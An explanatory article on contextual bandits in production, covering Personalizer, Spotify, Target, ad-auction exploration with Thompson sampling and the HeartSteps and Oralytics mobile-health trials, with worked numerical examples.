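In May 2017 Microsoft released a version of the service as a public preview, named Custom Decision Service. Microsoft Research says this pilot succeeded and became Azure Personalizer, a paid cloud product.

A customer's software sent Personalizer a Rank request with the context and the available actions, and received a choice. It later sent a Reward request with a score, which the customer defined. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* says that the service needs a few thousand rewards before it ranks well. That is a low requirement for a busy website, but it also means that those first rewards largely determine the early choices.

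In a post from late 2020, Microsoft claimed a 19-fold increase in engagement with the products that Personalizer chose for its own homepage. Z-Tech, a subsidiary of the brewer AB InBev, used the service to recommend stock to small grocery shops in Mexico, and reported nearly 100% more clicks on the personalised products. Z-Tech had previously featured the same products for every shop, which makes a large improvement plausible. But the post mentions no control group in either case, so these figures are weaker evidence than MSN's A/B test.

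Microsoft announced the end of the product in September 2023. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, customers could not set up new instances from 20 September. The company scheduled the whole service to be retired on 1 October 2026 and gave no reason in the notice.

### Recommendation bandits in 2025 and 2026

Spotify uses its own contextual bandit to set the balance between music and podcasts on its Home page. A fixed balance based on past listening would miss changes in what people want to hear between, say, a weekday morning and a Saturday night. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes the bandit's actions as a set of possible mixes. The reward is 1 if the listener engages with anything on the resulting page, for example by streaming it. A neural network predicts that reward from the listener's history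 and device and the time of day.

Spotify explores 1.5% of the time, compared with MSN's 33%. It also favors mixes close to each listener's usual one, because uniformly random mixes led people to ignore too many pages. Exploring this way loses less engagement, but it provides little evidence about mixes far from a person's habits.

For offline tests, Feijer and colleagues use inverse propensity scoring with a cap on the weights. The cap stops a few rare records from dominating the estimate but introduces some bias. In the example above, a cap of 3 would lower the weight of a politics click from 5 to 3 and the estimate from 5.5% to 4.5%.

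In a live A/B test, podcast recommendations from the bandit led to a stream 36.6% more often than those from a mix based on the last 90 days of listening. Across all recommendations the increase was 3.93%, and total listening time rose by only 1.28%. Spotify deployed the system in March 2025.

The retailer Target now uses LinUCB itself, 16 years after the Yahoo paper. Its product pages can show 18 different rows of recommendations, such as "Users also viewed", and LinUCB chooses and ranks seven of them. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, tested it for almost two weeks on pages that people reach from search engines and social media. Compared with a fixed ranking, clicks rose by 4.9% and the order rate by 2.8% on the web, and by 2.4% and 0.23% in the app. Target retrains the model once a day, much less often than MSN did, but its 18 rows are permanent,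 whereas news articles last for hours.

MSN's experience shows that bandit algorithms can sometimes be compared offline. Rath and colleagues call such comparison "inherently infeasible" because a log holds rewards only for the actions taken. That is too strong as a general claim, but it describes Target's difficulty well enough, because LinUCB always takes the highest-scoring actions. Without random choices, the alternatives have a propensity of zero, so inverse propensity scoring cannot estimate their rewards.

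Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports company, uses a bandit to change the products on sale rather than the order in which customers see them. In *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) sorted some of the company's paid contests into four groups and let the bandit make the contests in each group larger, smaller or the usual size, which gives 3⁴, or 81, possible actions. The reward combines revenue, short-term activity and an early indicator of whether customers will stay, each measured as the difference from the usual catalogue.

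In a test on 6 million users in February and March 2025, revenue rose by 0.42%. After Dream11 extended the system to all its users in May, the increase was 0.51%. Both increases were only just statistically significant (p = 0.041 and p = 0.034). The number of daily users did not change significantly in either period.

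## Online advertising: choosing which advertisement to show

Advertisers pay different amounts for clicks, whereas clicks on a news site are all worth the same. An advertising system therefore has to consider both how likely a visitor is to click and how much the click would earn. Its predictions also affect how much each advertiser pays.

### From prediction to payment

In pay-per-click advertising, an advertiser bids the most it will pay for one click, and pays nothing if the visitor doesn't click. The advertising space belongs to a publisher, such as a newspaper site. A platform auctions the space and shares the money with the publisher. Some companies, including search engines, are both.

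When a visitor opens a page, the platform predicts each eligible ad's click rate in that context and multiplies it by the bid. The result is the ad's expected revenue per showing, and the ad with the highest figure wins. Here is a made-up auction:

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Expected revenue per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 2.0% | $20 |
| B | $2.00 | 0.8% | $16 |

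Ad A wins despite its lower bid. In a first-price auction, its advertiser pays the $1.00 bid for each click. In a second-price auction, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have matched B's score, which is $0.016 / 0.02 = $0.80.

The platform knows the bids but has to learn the click rates. If its estimate of B's click rate rises from 0.8% to 0.9%, A still wins, but in a second-price auction A's price rises to $0.90 even though nobody has changed a bid.

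Some advertisers bid for purchases instead of clicks. The platform then has to predict both the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to a purchase. If 2% of showings get a click and 3% of clicks lead to a purchase, a bid of $40 per purchase is worth $24 per 1,000 showings.

### Who pays for exploration

Suppose a new ad, N, enters the auction with a bid of $1.50 and a predicted click rate of 1%. Its expected revenue is $15 per 1,000 showings, so it loses to A. If N's true click rate is 2%, it would earn $30, but the platform can learn the true rate only by showing the ad.

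Soboleva, Pudovikov and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied the "cold start" problem for Avito, a classified-advertising site. New ads have few clicks, so they rank low and get few more. An older ad can get stuck the same way after an unlucky start.

Trying N can be expensive. If its true click rate is 0.4%, then 1,000 showings at first price bring in $6 instead of A's $20. N's owner pays for only four clicks, so the platform and the publisher bear the $14 loss, and A's owner loses the visitors. If advertisers paid per showing instead, N's owner would pay for the trial.

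Soboleva and colleagues put an uncertainty bonus inside the auction. Their algorithm ranks ads by

P × [ S/N + √(δ ln t / N) ],

where P is the price per click, S the number of clicks, N the number of showings, t the number of rounds so far, and δ a constant that controls exploration. Showings in less visible positions count for less. If visitors notice a position 30% of the time, 1,000 showings there count as 300.

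Because the price multiplies the bonus as well as the estimate, an advertiser can get more exploration by bidding more. The bonus can also be several times any click rate in the table above. With δ = 1.5, the value in the paper's proof, and a million rounds, an ad with 1,000 showings gets a bonus of 14 percentage points. The bonus takes about 207,000 showings to fall to one point. Soboleva and colleagues also propose using the click-rate estimates of the platform's existing model to limit exploration and protect short-term income. They tested the method on synthetic and industrial data.

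*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) estimates that an advertising platform in Asia would maximise revenue by exploring substantially more than a calculation that ignores the auction would suggest. One possible reason is that a second-price auction uses the runner-up's score to set the winner's price, so the platform loses money if it underestimates the runner-up, even when the right ad wins. The estimates come from a model of past data and are mostly for exploration no more aggressive than the platform had already tried. They also leave out automated bidding and budget pacing, which spreads an advertiser's spending over time.

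Exploration does not always reduce clicks in the short run. *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (2015) tested Thompson sampling offline on a system that ranks several results at once, and found that a suitable form of it could raise the click-through rate even while collecting data.

### Thompson sampling with logistic regression

Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, applied the method to advertising at Yahoo. (Li is Lihong Li of the LinUCB paper.) They predicted clicks with logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight w and turns the weighted sum wᵀx into a probability:

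p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀx)).

A sum of 0 gives a click probability of 50%, and a sum of −3.89 gives 2%. The features describe the user, the page, the ad and combinations of these. Chapelle and Li stored them in a list of 2²⁴ numbers, about 16.8 million, nearly all zero each time an ad is shown.

Ordinary logistic regression keeps a single best value for each weight. The Bayesian version keeps a normal distribution for each weight, with a mean m and a precision q, which is 1 divided by the variance. Every weight starts with a mean of 0 and a low precision λ, which the engineer chooses. The system then works as follows:

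1. **Draw.** It draws a value for each weight at random from that weight's normal distribution.
2. **Score.** It uses the drawn weights to calculate a click probability for every eligible ad. In an auction, it would multiply this by the bid.
3. **Show.** It shows the ad with the highest score and records whether the visitor clicks.
4. **Update.** After a batch of showings, it finds the weights that minimise

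   ½ Σᵢ qᵢ(wᵢ − mᵢ)² + Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−yⱼ wᵀxⱼ)),

   where yⱼ is 1 for a click and −1 for no click. These weights become the new means. Each precision qᵢ then grows by Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

The first sum in step 4 penalizes moving a weight that has already been estimated from a lot of data, and the second penalizes fitting the new records badly. At a click rate of 2%, each showing adds only about 0.0196 to the precision, so 10,000 showings add 196 and bring the standard deviation down to about 0.07.

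### One choice between an old ad and a new one

In this simplified example, each ad has its own single weight and all bids are equal. Ad A has been shown 10,000 times. Ad N is new, and its starting distribution comes from similar ads.

| | Mean of the weight | Standard deviation | Click rate at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | −3.89 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Ad N | −4.60 | 0.60 | 1% |

A system that always chose the advertisement with the higher estimate would never show N. Suppose instead that Thompson sampling draws 2.07% for A, half a standard deviation above its mean, and 2.42% for N, one and a half above its mean. The visitor then sees N, as happens on about 12% of visits. If N's owner bid $1.50 against A's $1.00, N would appear on about 31% of visits.

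N's next few clicks matter a great deal. With equal bids, the update after its first 100 showings gives:

| Clicks in 100 showings | N's new estimate | Chance of showing N on the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 33% |

One click in 100 matches the predicted 1%, but N's chance still falls from 12% to 9% because it is now more certain that N is worse than A. Two more clicks would nearly quadruple that chance, but the same two clicks would raise A's estimated click rate only from 2.00% to 2.02%.

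### Simulated clicks on real ads

For their advertising test, Chapelle and Li used real visits and ads but simulated the clicks with a slightly altered version of a model they had trained on real clicks. They could not use Yahoo's replay method because, with hundreds of possible ads, it would have discarded almost every visit.

Each hour the algorithm chose ads for about 13,000 visits, and at the end of the hour it updated its model. The pool held 66,373 ads, of which an average of 1,364 were eligible for any one visit. Over four days, the methods had the following regret in click-through rate:

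| Method | Regret at its best setting | Regret at its worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% | 4.45% |
| LinUCB | 4.14% | 4.99% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.98% | 5.22% |
| Highest estimate, no exploration | 5.00% | – |
| Random choice | 31.95% | – |

The method with no exploration cut regret from 32% under random choice to 5%, so most of the improvement came from prediction. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of visitors made this method try different ads anyway, which fits theoretical results Slivkins reports for greedy algorithms. Thompson sampling cut the remaining regret by about a quarter.

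Epsilon-greedy gained almost nothing because its random picks were so poor. With ε at 2%, those picks alone would account for about 0.64 of its 5.22 percentage points of regret. Regret on the other 98% of visits is about 4.7%, so exploration did improve the model, but not by enough to make up for the regret from the random picks.

Thompson sampling did best when the researchers halved the standard deviations before each draw, which reduces exploration. In a separate simulation without context, reducing exploration often lowered the average regret too, but a few runs had very high regret.

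The simulated clicks followed the same type of model that the algorithms were fitting, but real visitors' clicks may not. The test is reasonable evidence for ranking the exploration methods, but it can't show how much money any of them would earn on a live site.

### When updates come late

Chapelle and Li also tested what happens when clicks reach the learner in batches. They simulated a pool of ten items that changed over time, like articles on a news page, and ran each algorithm for a million rounds. The regret below is the number of rewards lost, averaged over 100 runs:

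| Rounds between updates | Upper confidence bound | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Between updates, an upper confidence bound algorithm without context keeps making the same choice, so it may repeat a bad one 1,000 times. Thompson sampling makes a new draw each time, so it spreads its choices over all the plausible items.

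The researchers found a similar pattern when they replayed more than 34 million random showings from Yahoo's front page in June 2009. The upper confidence bound algorithm did well with a delay of 10 minutes, but its click rate fell markedly at longer delays. At a delay of an hour, Thompson sampling did significantly better than the other methods. The clicks came from real readers, but on news stories rather than ads. No live visitor saw a choice made by any of the algorithms in these tests.

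### Purchases that arrive days later

Late batches delay records of clicks and non-clicks equally, but purchase delays affect only the successes. Until a purchase happens, the click that led to it looks the same as a click that led to nothing, so recent records contain too many apparent failures.

Suppose two ads each get 100 clicks a day, and 10% of those clicks eventually lead to a purchase. Half of the purchases arrive within three days of the click, half of the rest within the next three days, and so on. If one ad has run for 30 days and the other for three, the logged purchase rate would be about 8.6% for the older ad and 2.8% for the newer one, although the two are equally good. A bandit that treated these rates as final would stop showing the new ad before most of its purchases had arrived.

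The operator can wait for the outcome before training the model, as MSN does for 10 minutes, but a 30-day wait would leave the model a month out of date. Training on an earlier signal, as Thumbtack does, avoids the wait but risks favouring the wrong action.

A statistical correction is also possible. Write p for the true purchase rate and F(e) for the share of purchases that arrive within e days of the click. A click of age e has then produced a recorded purchase with probability p × F(e), and the chance that a click without one will still lead to a purchase is

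p(1 − F(e)) / (1 − pF(e)).

In the example, this is 5.3% after three days and 0.3% after 15, so the model should count a three-day-old click without a purchase as only about half a failure. The new ad's 300 clicks give as much information as about 84 clicks with final outcomes, and roughly 8 purchases from 84 clicks gives the correct rate of 10%. Eight purchases is still a very small sample, and the correction will be wrong if the new product's buyers take longer to decide than earlier buyers did.

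### How predictions change later auctions

Advertising breaks the assumption that a bandit's choices do not affect later contexts, because advertisers and visitors both react to what the system does.

If ad A's owner has a budget of $80 a day, it buys 100 clicks at $0.80 each. If a higher estimate for B raises A's price to $0.90, the budget buys only 88 clicks, and A drops out of the auction earlier in the day. B then wins the evening visits, so the log contains more evidence about B and less about A. A's owner may also change the bid the next day.

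Inverse propensity scoring does not correct for this, because it can reweight the recorded showings but the bids and budgets in the log are still responses to the old predictions. Even an A/B test can mislead if the same advertisers' budgets pay for the advertisements shown to both groups of visitors, because heavy spending on one group leaves less for the other.

A search engine deciding how many ads to put on a page has to consider how visitors react. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a deployed system that uses recent searches to learn how many ads to show. A person who always sees many ads may search differently later, and randomising the number of ads separately for each search would not reveal that. The system therefore explores by keeping small groups of users on fixed numbers of ads and comparing their behaviour over time.

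### Exploration in production in 2025 and 2026

Many advertising systems still do little or no deliberate exploration. Soboleva and colleagues describe deep-learning models trained on past clicks as the prevailing approach. In *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking* (2026), Han, Moparthi and colleagues discuss two industrial systems from 2022 and 2024 that choose among versions of an ad by predicted click rate alone. Such a system needs a separate mechanism to try new versions.

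Han and colleagues built an alternative that explores for Roblox, a games platform. Companies that advertise games there upload several "creatives", which are different combinations of image, title and video for the same game. Roblox has too many creatives to run its most accurate model on all of them, so a system that needs less computation first picks a shortlist. The reward is whether the user goes on to play the game.

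The shortlisting system uses Thompson sampling for groups of users, such as people in the same location. When a creative has little data, the system bases its estimate partly on data from the campaign, and it bases the campaign's estimate partly on data from the game and the user group. If the campaign's play rate is μ and the creative has y plays in n showings, the creative's estimated play rate is (κμ + y) / (κ + n). The researchers calculate κ from past logs. It is the number of showings at which the creative's own record counts as much as the campaign's. With κ = 200 and μ = 2%, three plays in 50 showings give an estimate of 2.8%, instead of the raw 6%.

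Roblox put the system into production after a live A/B test, but the detailed comparison comes from a replay of logged requests. In the replay, the shortlist raised the predicted play rate by 8.14% over one random creative per campaign, while a random shortlist of the same size raised it by 2.80%. The accurate model supplied the predicted rates, so these percentages measure agreement with another model rather than extra plays by users.

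Without the random draws, the gain would have been 9.51%, so exploration lowered it by 1.37 points. The test replayed fixed records, so what the system learned from a new creative could not improve its later choices. The test therefore included the reduction from exploration but left out most of the benefit.

Meta has published live results, but they cover promotional emails and push notifications, not auctioned ads. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 versions of an email, 10 by human writers and 40 by a language model, on 5.1 million recipients. The first batch of recipients was split evenly between the versions, and Thompson sampling set the shares in the two later batches. The system used no facts about individual recipients, so it was a bandit without context.

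People opened the best machine-written email 45.1% more often than the best human-written one. In two smaller experiments, the lift was 46.7% for a push notification and 36.2% for another email. These lifts compare pieces of writing, and the main test included four times as many machine-written emails as human-written ones, so they don't measure what Thompson sampling added.

The stronger argument for exploration is that the predictions made before the test were poor. Meta's researchers had ranked the 50 emails with a model trained on earlier experiments. The model's first choice finished 43rd in the test, and the eventual winner had been 19th on its list. If Meta had sent everyone the model's first choice, it would have done worse than with an average human-written email.

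The researchers estimated the value of adaptive allocation by simulation, using the live open rates. Thompson sampling found a good email about as often as an even split did, but sent the weak ones to fewer people. Its regret during the test was 66% lower than that of sending everyone the best human-written email.

There is still little published evidence from live systems to support exploration among paid ads. TrackRevenue's 18% increase, from before 2017, is one of the few revenue figures, but it comes from a comparison between two systems that both explore.

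### Who gains from a recorded click

Clicks are evidence about what readers like in news recommendation, but in advertising they also cost somebody money, so each party has its own reasons to want more or fewer clicks in the log.

A **publisher** that receives 70% of the revenue earns $0.56 from each $0.80 click on its pages, no matter who clicks. The publisher gains from extra clicks on almost any ad, even if none of them leads to a sale.

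An advertiser pays for clicks on its own ad but benefits from a high estimated click rate. About 50 false clicks could raise A's estimate from 2% to 2.5%, which would cut its second-price charge from $0.80 to $0.64 per click. The false clicks would cost A's owner up to $40. At a saving of $0.16 per click, the owner would need 250 honest clicks to recover the money, and by then honest visitors would have brought the estimate most of the way back down. Manipulation is much cheaper for a new ad. In the Thompson sampling example, two extra clicks raised N's chance of being shown from 9% to 33%, and even at $1.50 each they would cost only $3.

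A competitor can use up A's $80 daily budget with 100 false clicks. But these clicks also raise A's estimated click rate, which helps A once its budget is renewed. This benefit to A is smaller if the platform ranks ads by predicted purchases, because clicks that never lead to a purchase lower A's estimated purchase rate.

A competitor can also harm A without clicking, by loading pages that show A's ad and ignoring it. A's estimated click rate then falls and its price rises. About 2,500 such showings would lower A's rate from 2% to 1.6%, where A ties with B's score. Under pay-per-click, the competitor would pay nothing for these showings.

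The platform earns money from every click it bills, including false ones. But advertisers who track their sales will eventually notice that clicks are worth less and lower their bids, so the platform also has a reason to remove false clicks. Refunding a false click corrects the advertiser's bill, but the click still affects which ads the system shows unless engineers also delete it from the training data.

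## Health prompts on phones: HeartSteps, Oralytics and larger trials

In a health app, the reward is something users do for their own benefit, such as walking or brushing their teeth, and no advertiser pays for it. Researchers have used contextual bandits to decide when these apps send prompts. HeartSteps encourages adults with mildly raised blood pressure to be more active, and Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes a third system, MiWaves, which decides twice a day whether to send advice to people who use cannabis.

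At each decision the app chooses between two actions, sending a prompt and staying silent. A prompt may lead to a walk if it is well timed, but a badly timed one achieves nothing and makes the user slightly more likely to ignore the next. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm in the second version of HeartSteps, and *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the one in Oralytics.

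| | HeartSteps | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Five a day for 90 days | Two a day for 70 days |
| Context | Location, recent activity, app use, recent prompts | Time of day, recent brushing, app use, recent prompts |
| Reward | Logarithm of steps in the next 30 minutes | Brushing quality, minus a cost for frequent prompts |
| Data the model learns from | The participant's own | All participants' |
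| Updates | Every night | Every Sunday |

The algorithm in HeartSteps has at most 450 decisions per participant to learn from, while MSN, at 1,000 requests a second, collects that many in under half a second.

### Randomising every decision

In an ordinary clinical trial, researchers randomise each person once, to treatment or control, while in a micro-randomised trial they randomise each participant again at every decision point. In the first HeartSteps study, which was micro-randomised, an app sent each of 37 inactive adults an activity suggestion with probability 0.3 at five times a day for 42 days, for a total of up to 7,770 randomisations.

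The analyst compares the half-hours after the phone sent a suggestion with those after it sent nothing. Chance alone decided whether it sent one, so a consistent difference is the effect of the suggestion. The analyst can also split the comparison by context, for example to see whether suggestions work better at home than elsewhere.

This design measures short-term effects well, but it can't show whether a person becomes fitter over a year. It also counts a walk as a gain even if the suggestion only made someone take their evening walk an hour earlier.

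Liao and colleagues built on several findings from the first study. How much a person had walked in the previous half-hour strongly predicted how much they would walk in the next one, but it did not significantly predict whether a suggestion would help. Suggestions became less effective the longer people stayed in the study, and people who had recently received many suggestions responded less.

### How HeartSteps decides

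The second version of HeartSteps keeps a separate model for each participant and starts it with estimates from the first study. At each of the five daily decision times, it does the following:

1. It checks whether a prompt is acceptable. If the phone's sensors suggest that the person is driving, it stays silent.
2. It predicts the effect of a prompt as f(s)ᵀβ. Here f(s) is a short list of facts about the situation, and β holds their weights. The facts are the person's location, how much their activity at this time of day has varied over the past week, their use of the app, and the number of recent prompts.
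3. It calculates the probability that the effect is larger than a threshold η, which stands for the burden that a prompt puts on later days.
4. It adjusts this probability to keep it away from 0 and 1, then sends the prompt with the resulting probability.

Step 3 is Thompson sampling with two actions, except that ordinary Thompson sampling would set η to zero. Each night the algorithm updates β and η with the day's data.

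To estimate the burden, HeartSteps keeps a running "dosage". At each decision time it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision. A prompt's contribution therefore halves in a little under three days. The algorithm then predicts how much a prompt will reduce later rewards, assuming it affects them only by raising the dosage, and sets η to that predicted loss. In the researchers' simulations, the best setting discounted later rewards by 10% per decision, so a reward two days away counted about a third as much as an immediate one.

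Liao and colleagues compared HeartSteps with ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores this loss, on simulated participants based on the 37 people in the first study. HeartSteps produced a higher reward for 29 of them. The average gain was equivalent to roughly 7% more steps in each half-hour, but the simulation used the same features and dosage variable as the HeartSteps algorithm, which probably favoured it.

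An early pilot with eight people exposed two weaknesses in the algorithm. One participant did not respond to suggestions, yet the app kept sending them with a probability of 20% to 40%. Another responded strongly at first, then less and less as the suggestions kept coming, but the algorithm took about six days to start cutting back.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, give a more cautious rule for the trial that followed. The app sends a prompt with probability 20% unless the algorithm thinks that the prompt is more likely than not to be worthwhile, and the probability then rises to a maximum of 80%. Suppose the predicted effect is 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, or about 10% more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The two rules then give:

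| Burden threshold η | Probability that the prompt is worthwhile | Chance of sending, 2019 design | Chance of sending, later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 69% | 51% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 10% | 20% |

For the participant who did not respond, the later rule would mean about one suggestion a day.

### Why the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1

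These limits reduce the reward. Suppose a prompt adds 60 steps when a person is at home and none elsewhere, and that half of all decisions happen at home. Always prompting at home and never elsewhere would add an average of 30 steps per decision. With limits of 20% and 80% on the probability of prompting, the app can add at most 24. Deciding by coin toss every time would add 15.

In return, the app can detect if prompts later start to work outdoors. The limits also make the data usable after the trial, because inverse propensity scoring then counts each record as at most five, compared with about 61 in the MSN example.

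### Action-centring: learning the effect and ignoring the baseline

People walk more on holiday and less when they are ill, whether or not their phone prompts them. The algorithm needs to estimate only how much a prompt changes their walking. But if its estimate of how much they would have walked anyway is wrong, it can attribute the effect of a change in routine to the prompts.

Here is a made-up participant for whom a prompt always adds exactly 50 steps:

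| Period | Chance of a prompt | Prompts | Steps after a prompt | Silences | Steps after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.8 | 80 | 550 | 20 | 500 |
| Work | 0.2 | 20 | 250 | 80 | 200 |

The average is 490 steps after a prompt and 260 when no prompt was sent. The apparent effect of 230 steps is more than four times the true one because most of the prompts came during the holiday.

Greenewald and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, proposed a correction that uses the algorithm's own randomness. Write A for the action (1 for a prompt and 0 for silence) and π for the probability of a prompt at that moment. Action-centring replaces A with A − π. If the effect is the same in every context, the estimate is

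β = Σ(A − π)R / Σ(A − π)²,

where R is the reward and the sums run over all decisions. In the holiday period, each prompt has a weight of 0.2 and each silence a weight of −0.8. The top of the fraction is then 80 × 0.2 × 550 − 20 × 0.8 × 500 = 800. The work period also gives 800, and the bottom of the fraction comes to 32. The estimate is 1,600/32 = 50 steps, which is correct.

The correction works because the positive and negative weights in each period cancel out. If the person had walked 1,000 extra steps in every half-hour of the holiday, the estimate would still be 50. In real data the weights cancel only on average, so a large unexplained baseline adds noise. Liao and colleagues therefore keep a rough model of the baseline as well:

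R = g(s)ᵀα₀ + π f(s)ᵀα₁ + (A − π) f(s)ᵀβ + noise.

The first two terms predict how much the person would walk on average in context s. Here g(s) is a longer list of facts that includes the temperature and the previous day's steps. Mistakes in these terms do not bias β as long as the model of the effect is right. If that model is wrong too, the method still finds a linear approximation to the effect.

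Action-centring requires the app to choose at random whether to send a prompt. If the app were certain to send one, A − π would be zero and the decision would add nothing to the estimate.

It also protects against only some kinds of false data. Liao and colleagues note that a wristband counts some hand movements as steps. If a participant shook the band at random times, the extra steps would mostly go into the baseline, but if they shook it only after prompts, the steps would count as an effect of the prompts.

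### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors, and an app could prompt them an hour before their usual morning and evening brushing times. The algorithm decided only whether to send a prompt, and other software chose the message at random from a large stock that included brushing feedback and chances to win a gift.

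The reward was the quality of the next brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty if the app had sent a prompt. A companion paper, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), gives the formula. One penalty applies if a person has received many prompts in the past week, and another if a person is already brushing well and has received more than a set number. The penalties make the algorithm less likely to try people's patience with prompts they don't need.

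There were only 140 decisions per person, so the researchers pooled the data, using one model for everybody and updating it each Sunday with all participants' records so far. They later checked this choice by simulating the trial 500 times with and without pooling. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but 0.3 seconds is a very small benefit, and there was no clear difference among the people who brushed worst.

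Pooling also means that data from each person's toothbrush affects the prompts other people receive, unlike in HeartSteps. About five people joined every two weeks, so the first updates relied on a handful of participants, and one person with odd data would have had far more influence then than at the end of the trial. Clinic staff registered each participant and checked that the toothbrush had recorded at least one session, so enrolling a fake participant would have been harder than in a study that recruits online.

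The trial also relied on the usual brushing times that participants gave before it began, which the system never updated. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), a later study of the same data, points out that people's actual brushing times can drift from the ones they gave. A prompt meant to arrive an hour before brushing could then arrive after it.

### Safeguards and failures

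Researchers must register a clinical trial's design in advance, and changing the algorithm during the trial makes the results hard to interpret or repeat. The Oralytics team therefore decided beforehand what the software should do when something broke.

Every morning, the system scheduled prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that could not fetch the new schedule could follow the last one it had. If the system could not build a schedule, it sent or withheld each prompt with equal probability. If data was missing or garbled, the system stored the record but did not learn from it. Staff checked every day whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts.

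The trial used all three fallbacks. The algorithm's server went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. As more people joined, the software exceeded a limit on data requests and received empty replies. Trella and colleagues also had to exclude seven of the 79 participants from their analysis because an engineering fault had saved their data incorrectly.

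The automatic checks missed some problems. Clinic staff once noticed on a dashboard that few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working properly, but another program had not waited long enough for its output and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Trella and colleagues recorded which decisions this affected. Without that record, an analyst could mistake the missing prompts for ones the algorithm had withheld at random, the same kind of error as a wrong propensity in MSN's log.

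### Did the algorithms really learn?

After a trial, researchers can plot how the algorithm's predictions changed for each participant. Some plots suggest that the algorithm learned. For example, one HeartSteps user's predicted benefit rose above zero in the first few days and stayed there. But an algorithm that acts at random and learns from noisy data will sometimes produce such a pattern by luck.

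Ghosh and colleagues used resampling to test whether patterns in the HeartSteps trial could be due to chance. They simulated a version of each participant for whom prompts had no effect, ran the algorithm on all of them, and repeated this 500 times. If a pattern was much stronger in the real trial than in the simulated ones, chance was an unlikely explanation. To test a single feature, such as location, they removed only that feature's influence on the prompts' effect.

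The trial had 91 participants, but many did not have enough usable data for every test. The researchers counted a person as showing a pattern if it held at least 90% of the time.

| Pattern in the algorithm's predictions | Participants | Comparison with the simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts almost always help, or almost never do | 18 of 63 | About 20% of trials had a more extreme count |
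| Prompts almost always help | 17 of 63 | More than in any trial |
| The effect depends on how much the person's activity varies | 39 of 60 | More than in any trial |
| The effect depends on location | 7 of 12 | More than in any trial |
| The effect depends on use of the app | 4 of 43 | Fewer than in the simulated trials |

The 17 people for whom prompts almost always seemed to help are evidence that the algorithm learned something real. The researchers looked at this group separately only after finding that the combined count of 18 was unremarkable, so the result needs confirmation. It is also weak evidence that the algorithm learned to use context, because if prompts nearly always help a person, the best policy is to send them all the time, and a bandit without context could learn that.

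The results for location and variation are better evidence for a contextual bandit. Prompts seemed to work better at home or at work than elsewhere, and at times of day when the person's activity had been steady. But the test shows only which situation has the larger predicted effect. Prompts could help in both situations, and then the best action would be the same. The location result also comes from only 12 people, and the analysis assumes that HeartSteps's linear model of the reward is correct.

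Trella and colleagues applied the same method to 16 combinations of circumstances in Oralytics. The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helped people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt did not help people who were already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third case, morning prompts for people who had been brushing badly, the predictions rose steadily during the trial, but simulated trials in which prompts had no effect produced a similar rise.

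### Did personalisation help people?

An algorithm can learn a real pattern without improving anyone's health by much. In the earlier example, an app that learned to prompt mainly at home would add 24 steps per decision compared with sending no prompts. Deciding by coin toss whether to send each prompt would add 15, so personalisation accounts for only 9.

The HeartSteps pilot can't separate the two. Its eight participants took an average of 125 more steps (about 43%) in the half-hour after each decision time than in their first week, when they wore a tracker but did not yet have the app. Seven of the eight improved. But the pilot had no control group, and the app included other features, such as weekly planning and reminders to stop sitting. The weather or the novelty of the app could also have contributed.

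Comparing one version of HeartSteps with another doesn't solve the problem either. The participants, technology and messages changed across its four deployments, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026).

An analyst could use the stored propensities, through inverse propensity scoring, to estimate how many steps people would have taken in the next half-hour if a coin flip had decided each prompt. The estimate would not include the burden of repeated prompts, because a different series of prompts would have left people more or less tired of them. Measuring that burden requires a trial in which one group receives prompts chosen by the learning algorithm and another receives random prompts equally often.

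A small study of people with diabetes did compare policies. *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (2016) reports that messages chosen by a learning algorithm increased walking time and speed. Blood-sugar control also improved more with the learned policy than with weekly reminders or policies that ignored the individual and the context. This is closer to the right comparison, but the improvement was related to how long people had taken part, and people who stay in a study tend to be more motivated.

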